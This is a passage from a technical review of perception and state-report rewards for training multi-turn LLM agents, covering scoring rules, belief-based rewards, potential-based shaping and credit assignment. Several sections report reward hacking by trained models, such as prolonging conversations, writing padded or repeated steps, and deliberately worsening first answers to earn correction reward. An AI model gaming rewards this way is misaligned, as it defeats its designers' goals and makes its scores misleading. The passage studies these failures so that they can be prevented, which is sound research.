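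The model answers the checklist separately from the main task. A good score therefore shows what the model can perceive when asked, which may be more than it noticed or used while solving the problem. The questions also point to the facts that matter.

### Scores that favour honest probabilities

A report can also give a probability for each possible state. The perception reward in the opening example was the probability that the report gave to the faulty machine. If C and D are equally likely to be faulty, "C or D, half each" always scores 0.5. "D, for certain" scores either 1 or 0, which also averages 0.5, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer the honest report.

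When the odds are uneven, the rule rewards exaggeration. Suppose the evidence supports 60% for C and 40% for D. Reporting those probabilities scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while reporting 100% for C scores 0.6.

A proper scoring rule is one under which a reporter gets the best expected score by stating the probabilities it actually holds. The Brier penalty is a well-known example. If q(j) is the reported probability for machine j and y(j) is 1 for the faulty machine and 0 for the others, the penalty is

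Brier = Σⱼ (q(j) − y(j))²

A lower penalty is better. The report "C or D, half each" always has a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The report "D, for certain" has a penalty of 0 if D is faulty and 1 + 1 = 2 if C is, for an average of 1. The table also includes two other reports and lists each report's squared distance from the exact posterior.

| Report | Average chance given to the true machine | Brier penalty if C is faulty | Brier penalty if D is faulty | Average Brier penalty | Squared distance from the posterior |
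|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C or D, half each | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C 70%, D 30% | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| D, for certain | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| One quarter each | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Another proper rule, the log score, is the logarithm of the probability a report gives to the true state. The honest report scores log 0.5, or −0.69. A report that gives the true machine zero probability scores minus infinity, so in practice designers have to cap the loss.

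The cap can create a new problem when the model lists possibilities without giving probabilities. Sin and colleagues use a game with the same structure as the repair task, in which an object is under one of four cups and the agent has already ruled out two. They treat a list such as "cups 2, 4" as giving each named cup equal probability. Their published scores imply a cap of −50. Under the log score alone, naming the right two cups scores −0.69, naming all four scores −1.39, and naming a single cup scores −25 on average. A model that is slightly unsure which two cups remain would therefore do best to name all four.

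Sin and colleagues therefore score the list mainly by the decision it implies. A program works out the best next action for an agent that believes the list, then checks how good that action is given the exact posterior. A list with both remaining cups sensibly implies looking under one of them, while a list with only cup 4 implies answering too early. This rule is proper too, but it can't separate lists that lead to the same action. They break such ties by adding two small terms, the log score and a penalty for including cups that the evidence has ruled out. In their worked example, a list of the right two cups scores −0.07, a list of all four scores −2.64, and a list of cup 4 alone scores −9.92.

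Many models express uncertainty in words, so a scorer has to decide what the words mean. In Agent-BRACE, the model marks each claim with a term ranging from "confirmed" to "unknown". To check how well these terms match reality, Singh and colleagues convert them to numbers, with "confirmed" as 1, "possible" as 0.5 and "unknown" as 0. The penalty for a single true-or-false claim is the squared difference between that number and the outcome. The average penalty falls from 0.40 to 0.28 over an episode. They describe this as better than chance, but answering 50% every time would give a lower penalty of 0.25.

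This is partly because the conversion turns "unknown" into 0, which means the claim is certainly false, even though the model's instructions define "unknown" as having no evidence. Early on, 68% of the claims marked "unknown" were true, so their average penalty was 0.68. Treating "unknown" as 50% would have made it 0.25.

Agent-BRACE also rewards the model for using all the certainty terms equally often. This discourages the model from marking everything "confirmed" by default, but it also penalises a model that has good reason to be certain about everything.

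### Scoring against the truth or the posterior

A proper rule applied to the truth favours the same report, on average, as a comparison with the posterior. If p is the posterior and q the report, the expected Brier penalty is

E[Brier] = Σⱼ (q(j) − p(j))² + 1 − Σⱼ p(j)²

The first sum is the squared distance between the report and the posterior. The rest depends only on the evidence and equals 0.5 in the repair example, the gap between the last two columns of the table.

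In a single episode, however, scoring against the true state and scoring against the posterior can rank reports differently. Suppose C is faulty and the model reports even odds in one attempt and 70% for C in the other. The evidence supports even odds, but the Brier penalties are 0.50 and 0.18, so GRPO gives the even-odds report an advantage of −1 and the 70% report +1. Adding more attempts to the group doesn't remove this error, because they usually share the same hidden state. The error cancels only over many tasks, including some in which D is faulty. Scoring by distance from the posterior gives the two reports penalties of 0 and 0.08, so the even-odds report gets the higher advantage in every episode.

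Scoring the agent's report against the posterior therefore removes a source of luck that would otherwise affect a perception reward as it does a terminal reward. Luck still affects which evidence the agent finds, but the score depends only on how well the report fits that evidence.

Averaging over many tasks doesn't help when the scoring rule is not proper. In the cups game, suppose a judge is given the object's location and scores the share of claims that are true. An agent that names both remaining cups gets 1/2, while an agent that names only one gets 1 or 0, which also averages 1/2 if the cups are equally likely. Sin and colleagues criticize the judge in Agent-BRACE on these grounds, although that judge also lowers the score when a true claim carries the wrong certainty term.

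Computing the posterior is practical only when the designer knows the rules of the task. In Sin and colleagues' training tasks, observations are never wrong, so the program can list every possible state and cross out those that conflict with what the agent has seen.

Yuan and colleagues do something similar in Minesweeper, where the player uncovers squares and tries to avoid hidden mines. Their program finds all the arrangements of mines that fit the visible numbers and calculates how often each square contains a mine. It then accepts a move that uncovers the square with the lowest risk, even if that square holds a mine. This method scores an action rather than a report, but it removes luck in the same way. It can take a lot of computing, because ten mines among forty covered squares can be arranged in about 850 million ways before the visible numbers rule any out.

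An exact posterior can still be the wrong target. If the simulator's rules or starting probabilities differ from those of the real task, the model learns to be confident when it shouldn't be. The posterior also uses all observations so far, so it is a fair standard only if the agent can still see them or has had a chance to record them. Sin and colleagues give the agent its full history of actions and observations at every turn.

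### Rewarding a rise in belief

Another approach needs no written report. If the training data include the right answer, a program can measure how much probability the model gives to that answer before and after each turn. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, define the reward for turn t as

ΔBeliefₜ = log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁

where bₜ is the probability given to the right answer after turn t. For a repair agent that updates correctly, the first two inspections raise this probability from 1/4 to 1/3 and then to 1/2, which earns 0.29 and 0.41.

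The measurement takes little compute. *A²TGPO* (2026) reports that it requires one extra pass of the answer through the network per turn. Long answers have tiny probabilities because the probabilities of their tokens, each below one, are multiplied together, so *TreeHCA* (2026) averages the log probability over the answer's tokens. The measure also drifts as training changes the model. *CIGPO* (2026) avoids this by taking the probabilities from a frozen copy, but the copy's probabilities may come to differ from those of the model in training.

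Auzina and colleagues tested whether the signal was meaningful in Twenty Questions, where the agent tries to identify a secret word. Two small Qwen3 models read games played by a much larger model, and their belief in the right word rose faster in the games that ended in success. The small models also succeeded more often in their own games when the question chosen from eight candidates was the one that raised this belief most. Choosing questions this way requires knowing the secret word, so it works only as a test or during training.

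With ordinary final rewards, a 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded 16.5% of the time and a 4-billion-parameter model 24.4%. Training with the belief reward raised these rates to 24.8% and 33.7%. The new method also calculated a separate advantage for each turn, so the belief reward may not account for all of the improvement.

The log ratio has no upper or lower limit, so it can outweigh the terminal reward. The best weight on it was 0.1, and training collapsed at 0.5 or more. Auzina and colleagues also ignore falls in belief, because large negative rewards made training unstable. As a result, a belief that rises from 1/4 to 1/2, falls back and rises again earns the same reward twice. If falls counted, the drop would cancel the reward for one of the rises.

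*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows why it matters to reward improvements in a belief's accuracy rather than the accuracy itself. In its experiment, a teaching agent talks with a simulated student whose preferred learning style is hidden, and a separate, frozen model estimates the style from the conversation. Rewarding the agent at every turn for the accuracy of that estimate taught it to prolong conversations, since each extra turn brought another reward. Rewarding only improvements removed this incentive. With Gemini as judge, the conversations of an agent trained on improvements in log probability won 81% of comparisons with those of the agent rewarded for accuracy itself. For improvements in plain probability, the figure was only 54.5%.

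They draw on a theorem that adding a reward for such changes leaves the best policy unchanged. In a conversation that ends, this holds exactly only if the designer also subtracts the reward for whatever the agent knows at the end. Otherwise the agent still has an incentive to finish well informed, but not to cycle through the same states.

Wan and colleagues also tried rewarding certainty without checking whether it was right. In one conversation the student asked for stories, but the teaching agent kept insisting on hands-on activities. Wan and colleagues explain that the agent was trying to make the frozen model certain that the student belonged to one type. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same risk for agents that search for documents, since a misleading document can make a model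 confidently wrong. Its reward therefore measures how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

Hu and colleagues also handle answers that differ only in wording, such as "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein". They sample several answers with and without the retrieved documents, group those that imply each other, and add up the probability of the correct group. This is fairer than scoring one exact wording, but it requires generating two sets of answers for each search and using another model to compare them. The method still assumes one correct meaning. Auzina and colleagues warn that when a task has several good solutions, rewarding belief in a single reference answer could make the model's outputs less varied.

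A rise in belief also depends on luck. If the repair agent inspects A first, it has a one-in-four chance of finding the fault and gaining 2 bits of information. Otherwise it gains only 0.42 bits. The expected information gain is the average over both results:

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.42 ≈ 0.81 bits

A reward based on this average is the same whatever the inspection finds. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) rewards questions in this way and adds a reward for reaching the right answer within three turns. The method requires the probability of each possible reply, so it is harder to apply where nobody can model the replies.

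Like any reward for improved belief, these rewards depend on the agent's choice of action as well as its perception. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, the belief being scored is the separate model's, so the agent receives the reward when the conversation reveals the student's preference, even if the agent itself fails to detect that preference.

### Which facts to score

A fact should be scored if knowing it could change what the agent should do, now or later. In a second task, Wan and colleagues have an agent recommend exercise to simulated users with 20 attributes, such as age, occupation and injuries. Only five affect which recommendation is best. An agent rewarded for learning all 20 would spend much of the conversation on irrelevant questions. The researchers instead define the hidden state as the best exercise strategy for that user, so an attribute matters only if it helps identify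 the strategy.

In open-ended tasks, a designer usually has to choose the facts by hand. For text adventure games, Singh and colleagues require every report to cover the agent's location, inventory and progress towards the goal, the connections between rooms, and the condition of objects. They forbid plans in the report, which keeps its accuracy separate from the quality of the agent's decisions.

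Scoring only the share of correct claims encourages padding. A repair agent could list nine obvious facts, get the location of the fault wrong and still score 90%. It could also leave out anything doubtful. Singh and colleagues counter omissions with a second score:

(new facts included / all new facts) × (1 − outdated claims / all claims)

If the latest observation contains four new facts, the report includes three, and one of its ten claims is out of date, the score is 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. This score encourages complete and current reports, but it gives every new fact equal weight.

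The form of the report affects how easy it is to check and how well the agent performs. Wang and colleagues trained agents to describe the state in ordinary language, as structured fields with coordinates, or in the symbols of a grid map. They did not reward accurate descriptions in this comparison. The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes.

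| Form of report | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Structured fields | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Grid symbols | 0.49 | 0.49 | not tested |

Structured reports are the easiest for a program to check, but in Sokoban they cut success by more than half. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble reading exact coordinates from an image. In the robot task, where the instructions listed object positions, structured reports did slightly better. One compromise is to let the agent write in ordinary language and have another model extract the fields, as Wang and colleagues do in some of their scoring. Another is to ask for one short line in a fixed format, like the list of possible cups, and leave the rest of the reasoning unformatted.

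### Labels without a simulator

Outside a simulator, no program holds the true state, but later observations often reveal parts of it. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions*, base a reward on these observations. Before training, they define a list of facts that matter for the task. At each step, the model marks each fact as true or false, and a program checks the marks against the next observation. If the model marks "the key is in the box" as true, then opens the box and finds it empty, that mark counts as wrong.

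Most facts can't be checked at every step, so the score covers only those that can:

reward = (checkable facts that the observation supports) / (all checkable facts)

If the next observation bears on three of ten facts and supports the model's marks on two of them, the reward is 2/3. If it bears on none, the model gets no consistency score for that step. The program also keeps a list of unconfirmed claims. When later evidence bears on one of them, the program assigns the credit or blame to the step where the model made the claim. Tang and colleagues define this list to include only facts the model marked as true, so later evidence can show that a claim was false but not that the model wrongly dismissed a fact.

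This method needs no judge and no hidden state, but someone must choose the facts and write the checks for each new kind of task. It still scores claims against the truth, so an agent with good evidence that the key was in the box loses credit if the box is empty. The agent can answer only true or false, so it can't say how sure it was. The agent's actions also determine what the program can check. If it never opens the box, its claim about the key may never be scored, so an agent could protect a doubtful claim by avoiding the evidence that would test it.

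## How does a perception reward enter the training update?

A score for a state report affects the model only when the training algorithm uses it to update the weights. A designer can add the score to the terminal reward, apply it only to the tokens of the report, give it only when the attempt succeeds, or use it to update only one part of the network. The designer can also drop the reward and train the model directly to predict the state.

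The four repair attempts from the opening example show how much the choice matters. Attempts 1 and 2 reported even odds on C and D and then repaired C, the faulty machine. Attempt 3 made the same report but repaired D, and attempt 4 reported A and repaired A. The first three attempts each had a perception score of 0.5, and the fourth had a score of 0. The table gives the GRPO advantages under different uses of these scores.

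| Attempt | Terminal reward only, all tokens | Score added, all tokens | Separate advantages: report tokens | Separate advantages: action tokens | Score added only after a success, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +0.96 | +0.58 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | +0.96 | +0.58 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.58 | +0.58 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1.35 | −1.73 | −1 | −1 |

### Adding the score to the episode reward

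The simplest method replaces the terminal reward with

r = r(terminal) + λ · r(perception)

where λ is a weight, set to 1 in the table. GRPO still calculates one advantage per attempt and, as *How Much, Then Where* (2026) points out, applies it to every turn and token. Training therefore discourages the correct report in attempt 3 less than before, but still discourages it. Only a weight above 4 would make that advantage positive, and training would then also reinforce the decision to repair D without checking.

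A small weight λ on the perception score doesn't always keep the score's influence small. If every attempt in a group fails, only the perception scores differ, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels λ. A weight of 0.01 then gives the same advantages as a weight of 1. The model can therefore learn from groups that would otherwise provide no training signal, but that signal comes entirely from the scorer and includes its mistakes.

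In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of addition on mathematics problems, using a learned model that grades reasoning steps. Adding the average step score to the outcome reward lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average accuracy from 49.9% to 47.3%, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's from 23.6% to 15.7%. Responses grew longer as the model learned to write verbose, repetitive steps that the grader scored highly. A program that checks state reports against a simulator wouldn't make the same grading errors.

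If the designer adds up the scores for each step instead of averaging them, a model can raise its reward by repeating steps, even when every score is correct. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that a model could earn very high totals by repeating unnecessary steps. In *Stop Summation* (2025), summed rewards led a model to write more "thinking" steps, which scored well, and fewer steps that worked towards a solution.

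Suppose the repair agent names the faulty machine after every inspection, receives a reward of 0.2 for each correct report and loses 0.1 for each inspection. Once it has found the fault, every further inspection adds a net 0.1, so with no limit on turns it maximizes its total reward by inspecting forever.

### Paying for changes in the score

The standard remedy is potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Klassen (2016), in a lecture of the same title, describes an earlier experiment that shows the need for it. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

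In potential-based shaping, the designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for every state, and adds to each step's reward

F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the step, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Over an episode of T steps, the added rewards sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot change where it starts, so the shaping shifts every policy's expected total reward by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

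For the repair agent, let Φ be 0.2 times the highest probability in the exact posterior, with no discounting (γ = 1). Φ therefore equals 0.2 once the evidence identifies the faulty machine. The table compares the totals from that point on.

| Further inspections before repairing | Task reward minus inspection costs | With 0.2 for each correct report | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
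| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| 50 | −4.0 | 6.0 | −4.2 |

A further inspection leaves Φ at 0.2, so it adds no shaping reward and still reduces the total by 0.1. Repairing the machine ends the episode and returns Φ to zero, which lowers every total by the same 0.2. The agent therefore does best to repair at once, as it would without shaping.

The guarantee holds only if the shaping uses the same discount factor as the task and the potential is bounded and does not depend on the policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses that the final potential must also be zero in tasks that end. Suppose two machines remain and inspecting reduces the reward by 0.55. Repairing one at random is worth 0.5, while inspecting first is worth 1 − 0.55 = 0.45, so repairing at random is better. If the designer forgets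 to return Φ to zero, the extra knowledge from inspecting adds 0.1 to its total, which becomes 0.55 and makes inspecting the better action.

A potential can depend on the history of actions and observations, or on a belief that a fixed program computes from them, so the agent doesn't need to see the true state. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) averages its potential over a belief about which stage of the task the agent has reached. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the task, adding a potential-based reward and rescaling the original reward are the only changes guaranteed not to make a worse policy look best.

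A guarantee about the best policy does not determine how fast a model will learn it. In ordinary GRPO, potential-based shaping has no effect if the designer adds it up over the episode. The sum is −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every attempt in a group because they all start from the same state, so subtracting the group's mean removes it. Shaping can help only when the algorithm gives different steps different credit. Klassen notes that learning would be easy if Φ equalled the best achievable value of each state. Allchin's reward for changes in the best achievable chance of success had this form.

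Some methods use the form of shaping without its guarantee that the best policy stays the same. *TACO* (2026) rewards the use of a tool by comparing the correctness of a trial answer before and after it. The paper presents the connection to shaping as an argument for the design, but does not claim the guarantee. Its training normalises the reward within a group, and the trial answer only approximates the value of the state.

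### When the potential scores the policy's own report

A perception reward scores the model's reports, and two policies with the same evidence can write different reports. The score is therefore not a fixed function of the task's state, so the theorem no longer applies. If a designer rewards the change in score from one report to the next, the total reward is the last score minus the first, and the policy controls both. The repair agent could first report "A, for certain", then correct itself later and earn a reward for the improvement.

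*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) describes the same exploit in training that rewards a model for correcting a flawed first answer: the model can earn more reward by making its first answer worse, which leaves more to correct. The researchers observed this problem in their own code, so they check that the accuracy of first answers does not fall.

A designer could restore the theorem by counting the reports as part of the history and setting the potential to zero before the first report and after the last. But the rewards for reporting would then always sum to zero, so an agent that wrote false reports would earn as much reward as an accurate one if both did equally well at the task. This shaping may help the model learn, but it gives the agent no lasting reason to report accurately.

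When the score uses the model's own probabilities, as Auzina and colleagues' belief reward does, the potential also changes during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a proof that the guarantee survives a potential that changes over time, while *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that it no longer applies directly if the potential and the policy change together. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that learned its potential from advice and was said to keep the guarantee. Later work showed that the method could change the best policy, and that correcting this removed much of the method's benefit. For the terms to cancel, the designer has to ensure that the amount subtracted on leaving a state equals the amount added on reaching it.

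### Which rewards preserve the best actions?

Potential-based shaping is sufficient to preserve the best policy, but a particular task may allow other rewards. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give an exact condition. For each history h and action a, let Q_out(h, a) be the best expected outcome the agent can still reach after taking a, and let Q_proc(h, a) be the best expected total of process rewards. Every policy that maximises the process reward also maximises the outcome if and only if, at every history h,

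{actions with the highest Q_proc(h, a)} ⊆ {actions with the highest Q_out(h, a)}

The process and outcome rewards can have very different sizes, as long as every action with the highest process reward is also among the best for the outcome. A tie for the highest between a good and a bad action breaks this condition, because a policy could choose either.

Adding a reward of 0.2 for each correct report fails this test because it ranks another inspection above the repair. The designer could instead keep the terminal reward and subtract the squared distance between each report and the exact posterior. An accurate report then incurs no penalty whatever the agent does next, so the best actions stay the same, while inaccurate reports reduce the reward. This works fully only for an agent that can report the posterior exactly, because one that makes errors could still reduce its penalties by finishing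 early.

Wu and colleagues also prove that the condition holds if every process value is within less than half the gap between the best and second-best actions' outcome values of its corresponding outcome value. For example, if the best action succeeds 90% of the time and the next best 70%, errors below 0.1 cannot change the choice.

In a test of this condition, small transformers were trained to identify a hidden target using tools of known reliability and cost. The task is simple enough for a program to compute the best policy. Models trained on the outcome reward behaved most like that policy. Models rewarded for the immediate progress from each tool call behaved more like a rule that looks only one step ahead. Adding a potential-based process reward to the outcome reward kept behaviour close to the best policy.

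The researchers then varied the share of later progress that counted towards the current action, from 0 to 1. Behaviour shifted towards the best policy at a share between 0.5 and 0.7, and violations of the condition disappeared between 0.90 and 0.95. Above that range, returns hardly changed. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that read plain-language descriptions of the tools showed the same contrast between outcome and one-step rewards.

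The transformers' estimates of the posterior were about equally accurate under all the rewards, even though their decisions differed. A badly chosen process reward can therefore worsen a model's decisions without making its estimates less accurate. The experiments used hand-written scoring rules on small tasks, so they don't show how much error from a learned judge would be tolerable.

### Separate advantages for reports and actions

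A designer can also mark where each report begins and ends, then apply advantages calculated from perception scores to the report tokens and advantages calculated from outcomes to the action tokens. In attempt 3, training then reinforces the report of even odds and discourages the repair of D. Attempt 2 still gets full credit for its lucky gamble, because the advantages for its action tokens depend only on the terminal reward.

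*Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) observes that most agent training doesn't separate reasoning tokens from action tokens. Some methods divide credit more finely than GRPO. For example, Wang and colleagues' Bi-Level GAE first estimates an advantage for each turn, then passes it back through that turn's tokens. But a report and an action in the same turn still share that credit.

If the perception and outcome rewards are completely separated, the report tokens receive no credit for helping the agent act, so an accurate report of a useless fact would receive the same reward as an accurate report of the fact that determines the right repair. *PDCR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) keeps both signals when training models to answer questions about images. It scores each step by how much the step raises the probability of the right answer, which measures usefulness more than accuracy. It then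 combines that step's advantage with the outcome advantage and applies the result to all the step's tokens.

Yoon and colleagues sort the steps by comparing how probable each one is with the real image and with a blank white one. A large difference marks a step as perception. In a sample they labelled separately, only 31.4% of steps were perception, so reasoning steps would largely determine the scale if they normalised all the scores together. They therefore normalise perception and reasoning scores separately.

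### Paying only when a condition is met

A designer can withhold the perception reward unless the attempt succeeds. *What Broke & Why* recommends this after a run in which a model's added rewards for good behaviour kept rising while its accuracy fell. According to the book, changing the rewards' weights doesn't fix the problem, because the model can still get the added rewards without solving the task.

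In the repair example, the condition removes the perception reward's effect. The two successes each total 1.5 and the two failures each total 0, so the advantages are still +1 and −1. The reward changes the advantages only if the successes have different perception scores. If attempt 2 had reached C by luck after a report that scored 0, its advantage would be +0.58 and attempt 1's would be +1.35.

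Xie, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared direct and conditional rewards in *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models to give intermediate answers while working through logic puzzles and questions that require several facts. Many of these answers resemble state reports, such as who is lying in a puzzle, although the model receives no new observations while reasoning. The conditional reward applied only if the final answer was correct, the format was valid, and batch accuracy had not fallen by more than a small margin since the previous batch. The table shows the percentage of problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved.

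| Reward for intermediate answers | Logic puzzles | Average of five test sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 41.6 |
| Direct | 31.3 | 39.2 |
| Conditional, credit for each correct answer | 49.8 | 47.8 |
| Conditional, all answers must be correct | 51.3 | 48.9 |
| Conditional, more credit for early answers | 53.3 | 50.1 |

Direct rewards lowered accuracy on four of the five sets. Xie and colleagues suggest the model prioritized correct intermediate answers over a correct solution. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the best conditional reward raised average accuracy from 70.4% to 74.3%. Xie and colleagues chose each model's best checkpoint by its test score, so all the figures are probably somewhat too high. The comparison doesn't show which of the three conditions mattered most.

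The conditional reward raised the average on four test sets from 34.6% to 44.9% when the model gave its intermediate answers while reasoning, but the gain was only 1.4 points when it gave them after it had finished. A state report may likewise help more if the agent writes it before choosing its action.

The main drawback of requiring success is that rewards become sparse again. When every attempt in a group fails, a correct report receives no reward. The condition can also be reversed, as in PEARL (Cho et al.), which uses a checklist of visual facts to guide updates to a model's reasoning.

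Ye and colleagues use step scores to choose which attempts to train on, but base the reward only on outcomes. They generate extra attempts, then keep the correct ones with the highest scores and the incorrect ones with the lowest. This raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy to 51.7%, compared with 49.9% for GRPO. For the Llama model, filtering both groups lowered accuracy from 23.6% to 22.7%, while filtering only the correct attempts by score raised it to 25.4%. The grader may have been less reliable on incorrect attempts from a model unlike the one it was trained for.

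### Updating only the part that perceives

Even with separate advantages, report tokens and action tokens usually update the same weights. Models that read images offer another option because they have distinct parts. A vision encoder extracts features from the image, a projector converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Under ordinary GRPO, an algebra mistake also penalises the encoder, even if it extracted every length in the diagram correctly.

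Cho and colleagues' method, Module-Specific Policy Optimization (MSPO), updates the encoder using only answers to the visual checklist, and updates the other two parts using only final answers. For each problem, the model attempts a solution 12 times and answers each checklist question 12 times. MSPO compares the 12 sets of checklist answers and gives each an advantage. A set with 80% correct passes the 70% threshold but could still receive a negative advantage if the others did better, so MSPO changes an advantage to zero when its sign conflicts with whether the set passed.

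It then multiplies the advantage by

0.9 · √(u(1 − u))

where u is the share of the 12 attempts that solved the problem. The result is 0.45 when half succeed and 0 when all or none do. The encoder therefore learns nothing from a problem that the model never solves, even if the checklist shows exactly what it misread.

The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks, in percent, after training on geometry problems.

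| Training | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.61 | 40.93 |
| GRPO | 35.20 | 41.98 |
| Best other method tested | 35.50 | 42.01 |
| MSPO | 37.21 | 44.03 |

When Cho and colleagues applied both objectives to all three parts of the smaller model, accuracy was 34.00%, below ordinary GRPO. Using the perception signal to train the projector as well as the encoder gave 35.36%. The same checklist could help or hurt accuracy, depending on which weights it changed.

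MSPO improved perception only slightly more than the rival methods did. On held-out geometry problems, the smaller model gave 7,084 correct checklist answers after MSPO, about 2.5% more than after PAPO, the next-best method on the benchmarks. MSPO also generates the checklist answers in addition to the usual attempts, so it uses more training data per problem than GRPO. A text-only agent has no such obvious division, because the same weights read the observation, write the report and choose the action.

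### Predicting the state as an auxiliary loss

With an auxiliary loss, a program supplies the true state and training directly raises the probability that the model gives to it. The quantity to minimise is

L = L(policy) + λ · (−log q(true state))

where L(policy) is the usual reinforcement-learning loss and q is the model's predicted probability. The second term updates every weight that contributes to the prediction, including any that the model also uses to choose actions. It is the log score with its sign reversed, so over many tasks it favours the exact posterior.

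A reward can reinforce only the reports that the model writes. If the model writes the correct report 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts has about an 8% chance of containing it. The auxiliary loss supplies the correct report every time. In the simplest case, the model chooses between one correct and one incorrect report, and writes the correct one with probability p. The average update towards the correct report is then proportional to p(1 − p) under a plain reward and to 1 − p under the auxiliary loss. At p = 0.01, these are 0.0099 and 0.99. GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduces this difference but doesn't eliminate it.

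The agent also receives no reward for its predictions, so it has no incentive to prolong the episode or seek out states that are easy to describe. But the prediction loss doesn't train the agent to use its predictions, so the network may represent the state correctly without using that representation to choose actions. The two objectives can also require conflicting changes to shared weights.

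## Do perception rewards improve agents that act over many turns?

Agents that receive a perception reward in training usually do better than similar agents that don't. But most experiments also changed something else, such as the format of the reports or the way training assigns credit. In the best-controlled comparison, agents with the reward did four percentage points better on average across three text games, but 13 points worse on one of them.

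### Writing state reports without a reward for accuracy

Wang and colleagues trained VAGEN's agents from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that reads images. The tasks were Sokoban, FrozenLake, finding an object in a simulated home, moving objects with a robot arm, and writing code that redraws a picture. Episodes were short. In Sokoban, for example, the agent had three turns of up to three moves each.

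Before every action, a VAGEN agent describes the current state, reasons about what to do and predicts the next state. Each part has its own tags, so a program can extract the description and the prediction. To test whether this format helps by itself, Wang and colleagues first trained agents with only the task reward and a small reward for following the format. The last row of the table shows the results when they added the accuracy reward and a new way of assigning credit. The scores are success rates, except for drawing, where they measure similarity to the original picture.

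| What the agent writes before acting | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Navigation | Robot arm | Drawing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| Free reasoning | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Current state and reasoning | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning and next state | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Current state, reasoning and next state | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
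| The same, with accuracy reward and new credit method | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Writing both reports raised the average from 0.67 to 0.76, and more than half of that gain came from the robot arm tasks. Describing only the current state lowered the average to 0.56, because that agent never completed a robot task. Its scores on the other tasks were about the same as with free reasoning, or better. Wang and colleagues suggest that using only one kind of report can hurt performance when a task is far from the model's prior knowledge. The zero on all four robot skills could also mean that this training run failed.

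### Rewarding accurate reports

VAGEN's full version gives each turn the reward

rₜ = 0.5 · (current-state score) + 0.5 · (next-state score) + format reward + task reward

The judge is GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model. It either grades a report as right or wrong, or extracts the facts for a program to check. Solving the task earns 10 points, while perfect reports in a three-turn Sokoban episode add at most 3.

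The judge checks fairly rough facts. In Sokoban it checks the directions between the player, the box and the target, and for the robot arm it accepts coordinates that are up to 10 units off. Under its instructions, it must also accept any Sokoban prediction once the box is on the target and any FrozenLake prediction once the player has reached the goal, so in those cases the perception reward partly repeats the task reward.

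The new credit method, Bi-Level GAE (generalised advantage estimation), deals with a problem in VAGEN's basic training, which adds up an episode's rewards and attaches the total to the final token. A wrong report on turn two would then count against a correct report on turn three. Bi-Level GAE starts by calculating one advantage per turn:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλ · Aₜ₊₁, where δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

Vₜ is the critic's estimate of the reward still to come, γ is the discount factor, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far credit is carried back. The algorithm adds Aₜ to the advantage of the turn's last token, then uses a second calculation of the same kind to carry it back through the turn's other tokens.

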